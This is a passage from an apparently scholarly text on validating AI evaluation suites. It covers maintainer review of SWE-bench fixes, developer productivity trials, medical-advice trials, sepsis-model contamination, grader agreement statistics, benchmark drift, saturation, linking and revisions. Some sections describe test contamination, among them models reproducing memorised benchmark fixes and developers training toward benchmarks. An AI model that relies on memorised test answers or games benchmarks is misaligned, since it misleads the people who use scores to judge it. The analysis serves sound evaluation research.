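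An outside result is the strongest substitute for a missing generative model because it can contradict the suite. The builders of a heuristic suite don't predict what the response matrix will look like, but anyone who chooses a system by its score is predicting that the choice will turn out well. The outcome doesn't depend on the suite's questions, graders or weights, so a fault in one of these is unlikely to make the scores match the outcome. Such a fault can make items within the suite agree with one another, as when a grader marks down decimals. Even a successful prediction doesn't show what the suite measures. A safety score might predict fewer complaints only because people use cautious systems less.

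### Which claims need an outside result

A claim about the tasks themselves, such as how well a system answers questions like GPQA's, doesn't need an outside criterion. But a claim that a system will help doctors or programmers needs results from doctors or programmers. For a claim about a construct such as reasoning, an outside result helps but is not enough, since many traits could predict the same outcome. Salaudeen and colleagues also want the standard of evidence to rise with the potential harm, so a claim about reasoning would need much stronger support in medical triage than in a puzzle game.

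### Passing tests and getting code accepted

SWE-bench Verified gives an AI agent a real bug report from an open-source project and runs automated tests on its fix. But a project uses a fix only if a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, agrees to merge it into the main code. METR (2026), which studies AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models, mixed with 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers which fixes were human.

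The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem.

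The gap is too large to be due to chance, but METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty about the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes. That rate is based on only 47 fixes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. The model with an unadjusted score of 34% could therefore have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the agents had no chance to revise their work, whereas human programmers normally do.

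A benchmark that overstates every model's usefulness equally can still rank the models correctly. But METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, even though the maintainers reviewed similar numbers of passing fixes from GPT-5 (61) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63). Models with nearly equal test scores may therefore differ in how useful their code is. Five models are too few to estimate how closely test scores correlate with usefulness.

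Adding more models would help only if they varied enough in ability. Suppose scores correlate at $r$ with usefulness across all systems, and an evaluator compares only the best ones, whose scores vary $u$ times as much as those of the full set. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation falls to

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r=0.8$ and $u=1/3$, the correlation among leading models is only 0.41. A benchmark can therefore separate good systems from poor ones very well even if this correlation is weak, but it is then less useful for choosing between the leading models.

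### Trials of developers' productivity

Employers care about how long work takes as well as whether a maintainer accepts it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to save them time. At the time, the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves.

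These results are compatible because the benchmark measures what an agent can do alone, while the trial measured how AI affected the speed of people who already knew their code well. But someone who had predicted a speed-up from the benchmark scores would have been wrong.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It reported in February 2026 that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

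METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and thinks they probably understate the benefit. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial left out the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

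Time is also an incomplete criterion, because some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. Surveys and records of ordinary use are cheaper than trials, but METR warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions and that records of use usually suffer from selection effects.

### Medical advice to members of the public

Medical benchmarks usually give a system all the relevant facts, but real users may leave some out or ignore the answer. Weidinger and colleagues report that, by December 2023, less than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with a system.

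*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. The 1,298 UK participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. They read medical scenarios, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

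When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

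The transcripts suggest where the process broke down. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 66–73% of the time, but many users did not include it in their final answer. Some of this gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation and users listed only 1.33, so the models had more chances to include a relevant one.

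The researchers then checked whether existing tests would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. Scores for each combination of model and scenario were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and in several cases the model scored above 80% on MedQA while users scored below 20%. Tests with language models playing the patients were little better at predicting users' results. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and they did well in different scenarios from real people.

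These comparisons mostly concern differences between the ten scenarios. The trial included only three models, so it cannot show whether models that do better on MedQA generally help people more. The participants were also imagining symptoms, and someone in real pain might behave differently.

The data are from August to October 2024, so developers had replaced these models long before the study appeared. Such delays are hard to avoid because recruiting and studying people takes longer than releasing a new model. The trial is therefore better evidence about how well exam-style tests predict results with users than about any model now in use.

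### When the outcome is also a measure

An outcome can be as hard to define as the trait a suite is supposed to measure. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a statistical prediction model rather than a chatbot, but researchers can compare its scores with the records of many thousands of patients.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, include a sepsis model among 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. They cite an evaluation in which the model's first version missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. They conclude that evaluators should measure how much a system changes what its users can do. That goal is sensible, but a collection of failures can't show how often systems with good scores disappoint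 in use, and later studies make the sepsis case less clear-cut.

The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The developer's own studies reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined independent studies and found a value of 0.65.

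Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed that the answer depends heavily on timing. Across 77,582 hospital stays, the figure was 0.87 when they used every prediction up to discharge and 0.62 with only predictions from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also left out predictions from after doctors had begun tests or treatment. The model had been using doctors' actions, such as ordering antibiotics, as signs of sepsis. This is a form of *criterion contamination*, in which something other than the quality being tested makes the score and the outcome agree. The same could happen in an AI evaluation if the people rating a system's usefulness had already seen its benchmark scores.

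The second version of the model largely corrected this fault. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported values between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The values were only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90, when the model had to identify sepsis before doctors acted. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many false alarms.

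The measured accuracy of a sepsis model depends on the definition of sepsis about as much as on the choice of hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the second version's predictions for 198,494 hospital visits with three established definitions. The accuracy was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. An AI evaluator who compares safety scores with "harmful incidents" faces the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as an incident.

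Even an accurate warning helps only if staff act on it. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared periods before and after doctors at one health system could see the model's scores. In the later period, 1.21% of patients died, while a statistical model predicted that 1.82% would have died without the warnings. This is encouraging, but the study was not randomized, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some or all of the difference.

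### Expert judgement as the criterion

Expert opinion is often the best available criterion when nobody can wait for results in use. Experts can judge whether each task is relevant, whether its answer key is right, and whether the suite leaves out anything important. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. OpenAI found that the tests in coding benchmarks do not always match the problem description, because the original programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so a test can reject a correct solution that takes a different approach.

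Human review of a suite's tasks can support claims about the tasks, but not predictions about results in use. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that would reject valid fixes, and METR found that problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked. Maintainers still rejected many of the fixes that passed the tests.

Experts can also judge a system's answers, but a suite may have too many for them to read. Builders therefore often use a language model as the grader and check a sample of its verdicts against an expert's. Suppose the model and the expert both judge 1,000 responses from each of two systems.

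| AI grader | Expert | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 370 | 90 |
| Harmful | Harmless | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 370 | 650 |

They agree on 74% of the responses from each system. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each grader handed out the same number of "harmful" verdicts at random. Kappa is 0.49 for system A but only 0.25 for system B. The graders may be equally good at judging both systems, because kappa also falls when one verdict is much rarer than the other. A single cut-off for acceptable agreement is therefore a poor way to approve an AI grader.

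Treating the expert as always right is no better. By that standard, the AI grader catches 82% of the harmful responses from system A (370 of 450) but only 53% of those from system B (90 of 170). Some of its apparent mistakes may be the expert's, since experts disagree with one another. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of fixes that other maintainers had merged.

Using several experts helps, but a majority vote hides how much they disagree. If six out of ten experts call a response harmful, an AI grader that calls it harmless agrees with the other four, so it should lose less credit than if it had contradicted all ten. Evaluators can instead compare the grader's verdicts with the share of experts who chose each one. They can also compare how often the grader agrees with the experts to how often the experts agree with one another.

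Evaluators can also avoid doubtful cases. In the Oxford medical trial, three doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the best course of action. This made the answer key more reliable, but it probably also made the scenarios clearer than many real illnesses.

### Judging graders without a known right answer

In 1980, the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two tests for a medical condition when neither is reliable enough to serve as the standard. The method treats each patient's true status, having the condition or not, as a hidden category, or *latent class*. It needs results from two groups in which the condition occurs at different rates.

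The same method can assess the AI grader and the expert, with the two systems as the groups. Let $\pi_k$ be the true share of harmful responses from system *k*. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the shares of harmful responses that the AI grader and the expert correctly identify, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ the shares of harmless responses that they correctly pass. The probability that both call a response harmful is

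$$\pi_kS_1S_2+(1-\pi_k)(1-C_1)(1-C_2)$$

The first part covers harmful responses that both catch, and the second covers harmless responses that both wrongly flag as harmful. Similar equations describe the other three rows of the table. Each system's four counts must add up to 1,000, so only three are free to vary. The two systems therefore give six independent numbers, just enough to find the six unknowns.

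In the example, half of system A's responses are harmful and a tenth of system B's are. The AI grader catches 90% of harmful responses and passes 80% of harmless ones, while the expert catches 80% and passes 90%. For system A, the formula gives $0.5\times0.9\times0.8+0.5\times0.2\times0.1=0.37$, which matches the 370 in the table. The equations have a second solution with "harmful" and "harmless" swapped, which the analyst rules out by assuming the graders do better than chance. A comparison that treated the expert as always right would not have shown that the AI grader catches more harmful responses than the expert does.

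The calculation assumes that the two graders make mistakes independently among truly harmful responses, and also among harmless ones. This is the same kind of local independence that the item statistics required, and it can easily fail. Both graders might misjudge a response because its tone is polite, or the expert might see the AI grader's verdict before deciding. The method counts shared mistakes as accuracy, so if two graders always gave the same verdict, it would rate both as perfect even if both were wrong a fifth of the time. Two language models with similar training are therefore a poor pair for this purpose.

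The method also assumes that each grader is equally accurate on both systems. This fails if system A's harmful responses are blatant and system B's are subtle. It further assumes that every response is either harmful or harmless. If the experts disagree because they define "harmful" differently, there is no single true answer to estimate, and the evaluator needs to settle the definition or report the different views separately.

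With two graders and two systems, estimating the unknowns uses all the data, so none is left to test these assumptions. Adding a third grader who works differently from the others, such as a specialist who checks whether the dangerous instructions would actually work, gives 14 independent counts and only eight unknowns, so the analyst can check whether the model fits. A bad fit would show that at least one assumption is wrong, but a good fit could still occur if all three graders shared a blind spot.

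## Evidence over time: drift and revision

People compare scores from suites that have been in use for years, but what a score means can change in that time. This is called *drift*, and it is distinct from a change in the systems tested. Suppose the best score on a coding suite rises from 70 to 80 in a year. Systems may have become better at coding, but developers may also have trained on the questions, the graders may have become more lenient, or the suite's builders may have deleted some faulty tasks.

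Two comparisons help separate these explanations. An evaluator can re-run *frozen* systems, whose stored weights cannot change. The evaluator can also test new systems on items that no developer has seen but that match the old ones in content and difficulty. The table shows the results to expect if only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Frozen systems on the suite | New systems on the suite | New systems on fresh items |
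|---|---|---|---|
| Better systems | No change | Up | Up |
| Leaked or trained-on items | No change | Up | No change |
| Saturation | No change | Stuck near the maximum | Stuck near the maximum |
| Different grader or tools | Up or down | Up or down | Up or down |
| Outdated answer key | No change | Down | No change |
| Edits to the suite | Up or down | Up or down | No change |

The row on outdated answers may look odd because an outdated key can favor an older system. If a question asks who holds a public office and the key is out of date, a frozen system that learned the old answer keeps its mark, while a newer system loses the mark for answering correctly. Once the builders update the key, the frozen system loses the mark instead. Tasks that depend on live websites are different because a changed site can break them for every system.

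Outsiders cannot freeze a model that runs only on a company's servers, so the reference systems need downloadable weights. These systems will often be weaker than the ones people most want to compare.

### Leaked questions and training to the test

A new system's lower score on fresh questions suggests contamination only if the fresh questions are no harder. Frozen systems can help here, provided they are older than the suite and so cannot have trained on it. Suppose they average 70 on the old questions and 68 on the fresh ones, while a new system scores 84 and 74. The new system's gap is 10 points, of which about 2 come from difficulty:

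$$(84-74)-(70-68)=8$$

The other 8 points probably come from contamination. This assumes that the fresh questions are 2 points harder for strong systems as well as weak ones, which becomes doubtful near the top of the scale.

A more direct method is to ask a model for the answers. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to get details of the benchmark's software fixes from three other models. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or wording from the task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the exact pattern that the fix used to check usernames. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

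OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training. The examples prove that exposure happened, and OpenAI also found signs that exposure helps models pass tasks whose descriptions leave out necessary details. But OpenAI does not estimate how many points exposure adds, so real progress may still account for much of the recent gains.

Even if a suite never leaks, its scores can become misleading if developers train on similar tasks. METR rates AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so passing one or two more would noticeably raise a system's horizon. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, areas that OpenAI had openly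 targeted when training its Codex models. The post acknowledges that developers probably have reasons to work on these skills other than raising their time horizons.

Whether such training is a problem depends on the claim being made about the score. A system trained on machine-learning engineering tasks may become better at that work, and its higher score is then correct. The score becomes misleading if people read it as a measure of software work in general. To check whether the improvement extends that far, an evaluator can add tasks from related areas that developers have less reason to train on and see whether those scores also rise.

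Keeping the questions private prevents memorisation but doesn't remove the incentive to train for the benchmark. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. The developers learned which abilities each benchmark rewarded by watching how their scores changed. Switching to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation builds in a mismatch between what benchmarks reward and what customers need, so its results are hypotheses to test in the real market, as Dave and colleagues intend. The results suggest that private questions cannot make up for a poor choice of tasks.

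### When most systems pass

A suite is *saturated* when the systems people want to compare all score close to the maximum. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of a system's estimated ability is about

$$\mathrm{SE}(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

where $p_j$ is the system's chance of success on item *j*. On 400 equally difficult items, the error is 0.10 for a system that passes half of them and 0.50 for one that passes 99%. The standard error of the percentage moves the other way, from 2.5 points to 0.5. A saturated suite therefore gives results that look more precise while they reveal less about ability.

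METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, and its progress report for February (METR (2026)) already called the new version nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

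Saturation also makes results depend more on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Without any new tests being run, progress therefore looked a little slower.

### Watching for drift

Factories use *control charts*, which the engineer Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, to detect when a process changes. An evaluator can apply the same method to a frozen system. Suppose repeated runs under the original conditions average 62 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the average, here 58.4 and 65.6, and a later score outside them is a reason to investigate.

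The limits have to come from repeated runs, because scores vary even between identical set-ups, by up to 6 points in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. Some false alarms are inevitable. If scores are normally distributed, an unchanged system's score falls outside the limits in about 0.3% of runs, so an evaluator who checks five systems every month has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

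Three-sigma limits are slow to catch small, lasting changes. If a new grader lowers scores by one standard deviation, it takes 44 runs on average for one of them to fall outside the limits. A *cumulative sum chart* is faster because it adds up small deviations:

$$C_t=\max\!\left(0,\;C_{t-1}+\frac{m-x_t}{s}-0.5\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest score, $m$ is the usual average, $s$ is the standard deviation, and the sum starts at 0. If the alarm goes off when $C_t$ passes 5, the same fall takes about ten runs to detect. A second sum with the sign reversed detects rises.

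A chart doesn't show what caused a change, so the evaluator also needs a dated log of every change to the items, answer key, prompts, graders, tools, time limits and weights. METR's public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has a dated list of updates that includes the March correction. If the log suggests that the grader caused the change, the evaluator can mark stored answers with the old and new graders to measure the grader's effect without new runs.

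Evaluators can also track single items across generations of systems. Under the Rasch model, when systems improve, the log-odds of success should rise by roughly the same amount on every item. Suppose most items that had a 30% pass rate now have a pass rate of about 60%, a rise of 1.25 in log-odds, but one item has gone from 30% to 95%, a rise of 3.79. That item may have leaked, or it may need a skill that only newer systems have. An item that has become harder relative to the others may have an outdated answer key or a broken environment.

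Such jumps often occur by chance. With 20 systems in a generation, a pass rate of 60% has a standard error of about 11 points even if the systems are unrelated. A jump across many items from the same source, such as a single code repository, is better evidence of a leak than a jump in one item.

There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 publications that present a way to monitor AI systems in use. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine tested the method in live use. Monitoring an evaluation suite is easier because the evaluator controls the inputs. The evaluator can also test the alarm, for instance by deliberately swapping the grader for one run.

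### Linking an old version to a new one

When builders replace items, old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. *Linking* estimates which score on one version corresponds to a given score on the other. The simplest way to do this is to run the same systems on both versions. Suppose ten systems average 62 on the old version and 55 on the new one. An eleventh system, run only on the new version, scores 60. If the new version is 7 points harder for every system, the eleventh would have scored about 67 on the old one.

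The average alone can't show whether the shift is uniform. If all ten systems lost between 5 and 9 points, with a standard deviation of 2, the newcomer's converted score is 67, with a 95% range of about 5 points either way. If instead five systems that specialise in coding lost 1 point each and five general systems lost 13 each, the average loss is still 7, but the converted score is 61 if the newcomer resembles the coding systems and 73 if it resembles the general ones. No single conversion is right for both groups, and the new version may measure something else, such as a mixture of skills that depends more on coding.

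Uneven shifts sometimes have a simpler cause. The new version may spread systems out more because it has more items of suitable difficulty. If the ten scores have a standard deviation $s_x$ on the old version and $s_y$ on the new one, the evaluator can correct for this with

$$\hat x=\bar x+\frac{s_x}{s_y}(y-\bar y)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two averages and $y$ is the newcomer's score. With standard deviations of 10 and 15, a new score of 60 corresponds to 65.3 instead of 67. Plotting each system's old score against its new one shows whether a straight line is reasonable. If systems with nearly equal old scores get very different new ones, rescaling cannot fix the problem.

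When the old systems are no longer available to run, the builders can keep some *anchor items* unchanged in both versions of the suite. Suppose last year's systems averaged 64 on the anchors and 62 on the whole old suite, while this year's average 70 on the same anchors and 55 on the whole new suite. The total has fallen, but the higher anchor scores suggest that the systems are better and the new items harder. The anchors should cover the same mixture of content as the full suite, because otherwise improvement in one area could look like improvement in everything.

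An item response model can extend this to many benchmarks, as in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The AI models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough results overlap to connect them.

Anchors have usually been public for longer than other items, so they are the most likely to have leaked. A leaked anchor makes new systems look more able and new items look harder than they are. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of AI falls at a constant level of quality, using benchmark results to measure quality. Its main estimate is that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Excluding benchmarks suspected of contamination changed that estimate by 0.49 log points, even though the ranking of models was almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. The exclusion changed the distances between models, which determine how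 fast quality seems to rise.

### Four revisions

Truong and colleagues report that correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place. This can happen when strong systems rarely miss sound questions, because the faulty questions then determine the ranking. For example, if one system misses 5 of the 909 sound questions and 60 of the 88 faulty ones, and another misses 20 and 30 respectively, the first scores 93.5% on the full benchmark and the second 95.0%. Without the faulty questions, the first leads by 99.4% to 97.8%.

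A correction like this needs no new runs if the systems' answers were saved, as they are in HELM. Each of those systems can then be scored on both versions. A percentage copied from an old paper can't be compared with the corrected scores.

#### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create in 2024, and recommended that others do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault was a test that passed only a specific implementation, such as one using a function name that was not in the task description.

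That percentage applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, which would have left very little room for scores to improve. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included memorized information about when the software had added an option that the tests required but the description left out.

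OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, where its probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination. But it did not repair the old tasks and re-score earlier models, or provide a way to convert scores between the two benchmarks. The old scores can still be compared with one another, as far as the old benchmark's faults allow, but not directly with the new ones. Running a dozen older models on both benchmarks would have been enough for a rough conversion.

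#### METR's time horizons

METR re-ran some of the old systems when it revised its suite. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It estimated new time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old version, and published the old and new figures in minutes. Some of the other models were no longer available, and some needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools.

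| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Averaged as ratios, these changes amount to a fall of only 4%, but the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, widening the gap between them. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. The new estimates mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, but the two suites share many tasks, so those intervals overstate how much the results should differ by chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

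METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old program. On the new tasks, METR ran three models with both programs, and each model's time horizon was nearly the same with either one. METR therefore attributes most of the revision to the change in tasks and random variation.

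For the trend since 2019, METR combined its new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the revision made no difference, because both versions of the trend use the same earliest points.

Even a perfectly linked scale may not have equal steps, so a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate need not mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

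Re-analysing the same tasks can also miss drift caused by replacing them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks had shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%.

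METR revised its evaluations again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress in these capabilities is also becoming harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Such tasks may be closer to real research, but they probably draw on different abilities from coding. Adding them is therefore unlikely to shift results uniformly, and it would be safer to report separate trends for the two kinds of task.

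#### A composite index

The company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that averages many benchmarks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, but that progress had made a change urgent. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. The company's home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, dates version 4.3 to three days later. Version 5 followed on 27 October.

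Version 5 removed three benchmarks, added two and upgraded three others. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best model's lead over the best open-weights model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, went from 3 points to 12. (The company counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its developer had not yet released the weights.) Someone who compared the two leads might conclude that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

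The gap widened partly because version 5 spreads scores further apart. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5, and for GPT-6.1 Sol it grew from 10 points to 20. Scaling the old gap of 3 points by the same ratios would give only 4 to 6 points. The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the rest. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which is new to the index and has a weight of 15%, Kimi scored 34% and the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59%. That difference alone adds nearly 4 points to the gap.

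Changes to individual benchmarks also make it difficult to convert between old and new scores. Models lost 2 points on average on the revised AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and false answers, but the median loss was only 0.6. A few models therefore lost much more than the rest, and adding 2 points to every new score would overcorrect for most models. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, now leaves out 30 of its 70 questions because seven leading models solved them in every attempt. A score of 72% on the remaining 40 corresponds to 84% on the full set if the model still solves all 30 omitted questions, but this conversion overstates the score of a weaker model that misses some of them.

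Scores on version 5 are therefore not comparable with those on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to follow models over time on one continuous scale. Having two indexes is a good approach, because an index for choosing a current model should change when its tasks become too easy, while a record of progress needs continuity. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes its methods, also lists 14 retired evaluations and includes a version history.

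### Revising until the ranking looks right

Every change in these cases had a plausible reason, but builders usually know how a change will affect the ranking before they adopt it, and they may look harder for faults when a favourite system does badly. Suppose two systems are equally good and the builders can choose among five defensible versions of the suite. If each version independently had an even chance of putting either system ahead, the favoured system would lead on at least one version 97% of the time. Real versions share many items, so the chance is lower, but the builders could still reach the ranking they want through defensible changes alone.

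The faults an audit finds also depend on which tasks it reviews. OpenAI's engineers reviewed tasks that o3 had often failed, which is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct work but a poor way to find tests that accept incorrect work, since answers to those tasks are wrongly marked as passes. An audit that corrects only wrongly failed answers can only raise scores. Builders should therefore also review a random sample of passes, ideally with reviewers who don't know which system gave each answer or how a correction would affect the ranking.

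Builders can also set the rules before they see the results. For example, they might decide to remove a question when all reference systems have passed it in five runs, change a key only when two independent experts agree, and move to a new version at most twice a year. Zhu preregistered the plan for checking the quality measure, so the large effect of the suspect benchmarks could not be dropped from the analysis unnoticed. Urgent corrections may still need an exception, which builders can record in the version log with the reason.

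Publishing both versions for a while lets readers judge the effect of a revision themselves. METR's results page still offers the old estimates beside the new ones, and its table of changes shows that the shift was uneven, which readers couldn't see from a single new chart. Running both versions takes more work, but running them on a linking set of ten or so varied systems may be enough if the shifts are fairly uniform. The builders should report the change for each system as well as the average.

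Some suites can't be repaired, and it helps to decide in advance when to stop using them. A builder might retire a suite when the leading systems' confidence intervals overlap on every release for six months, or when new systems score far higher on old items than on matched new ones. METR's notice about measurements above 16 hours is a useful intermediate step, because it withdraws support for the top of the scale but leaves the rest usable.

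*BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, lists retirement as the last of five stages in a benchmark's life. It recommends telling users about the retirement plan, archiving the data, code and documentation, and marking the benchmark as retired. The review did not score its 24 benchmarks on this stage, because nobody can assess the retirement of a benchmark still in use. Archiving is especially important for drift because, if the old items, answers and grading code survive, someone who later finds a fault can re-score the old systems, and a future version can still be linked to earlier ones.

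## Warning signals and pass-fail tests

A statistic is used as a pass-fail test when crossing a threshold automatically deletes a question or retires a suite. Most of the checks described so far work better as warnings, which someone investigates before acting. Because of that investigation, a warning can be wrong quite often and still be useful, but a pass-fail test has to be right on its own. Diagnostics are also much better at raising doubts about a suite than at showing that it is sound.

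### What a pass leaves open

Doshi-Velez and Glassman write in *Contextual Evaluation of AI* that the tests developers run on an AI system before release "can only be used to flag problems". If a language model summarises a few patients' notes badly, we should doubt its other summaries, but if it summarises them well, we still know little about how it will handle other documents, or readers who want something different from a summary. We also learn more when an evaluation suite fails a check than when it passes one, though for slightly different reasons.

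Several accounts of a suite can predict the same statistics. Researchers usually count a comparative fit index above 0.95 as a good fit. Kearns's models with and without system size both pass this test, although the scores reflect different things in each. Thomson's artificial world, which has no general ability, would also pass.

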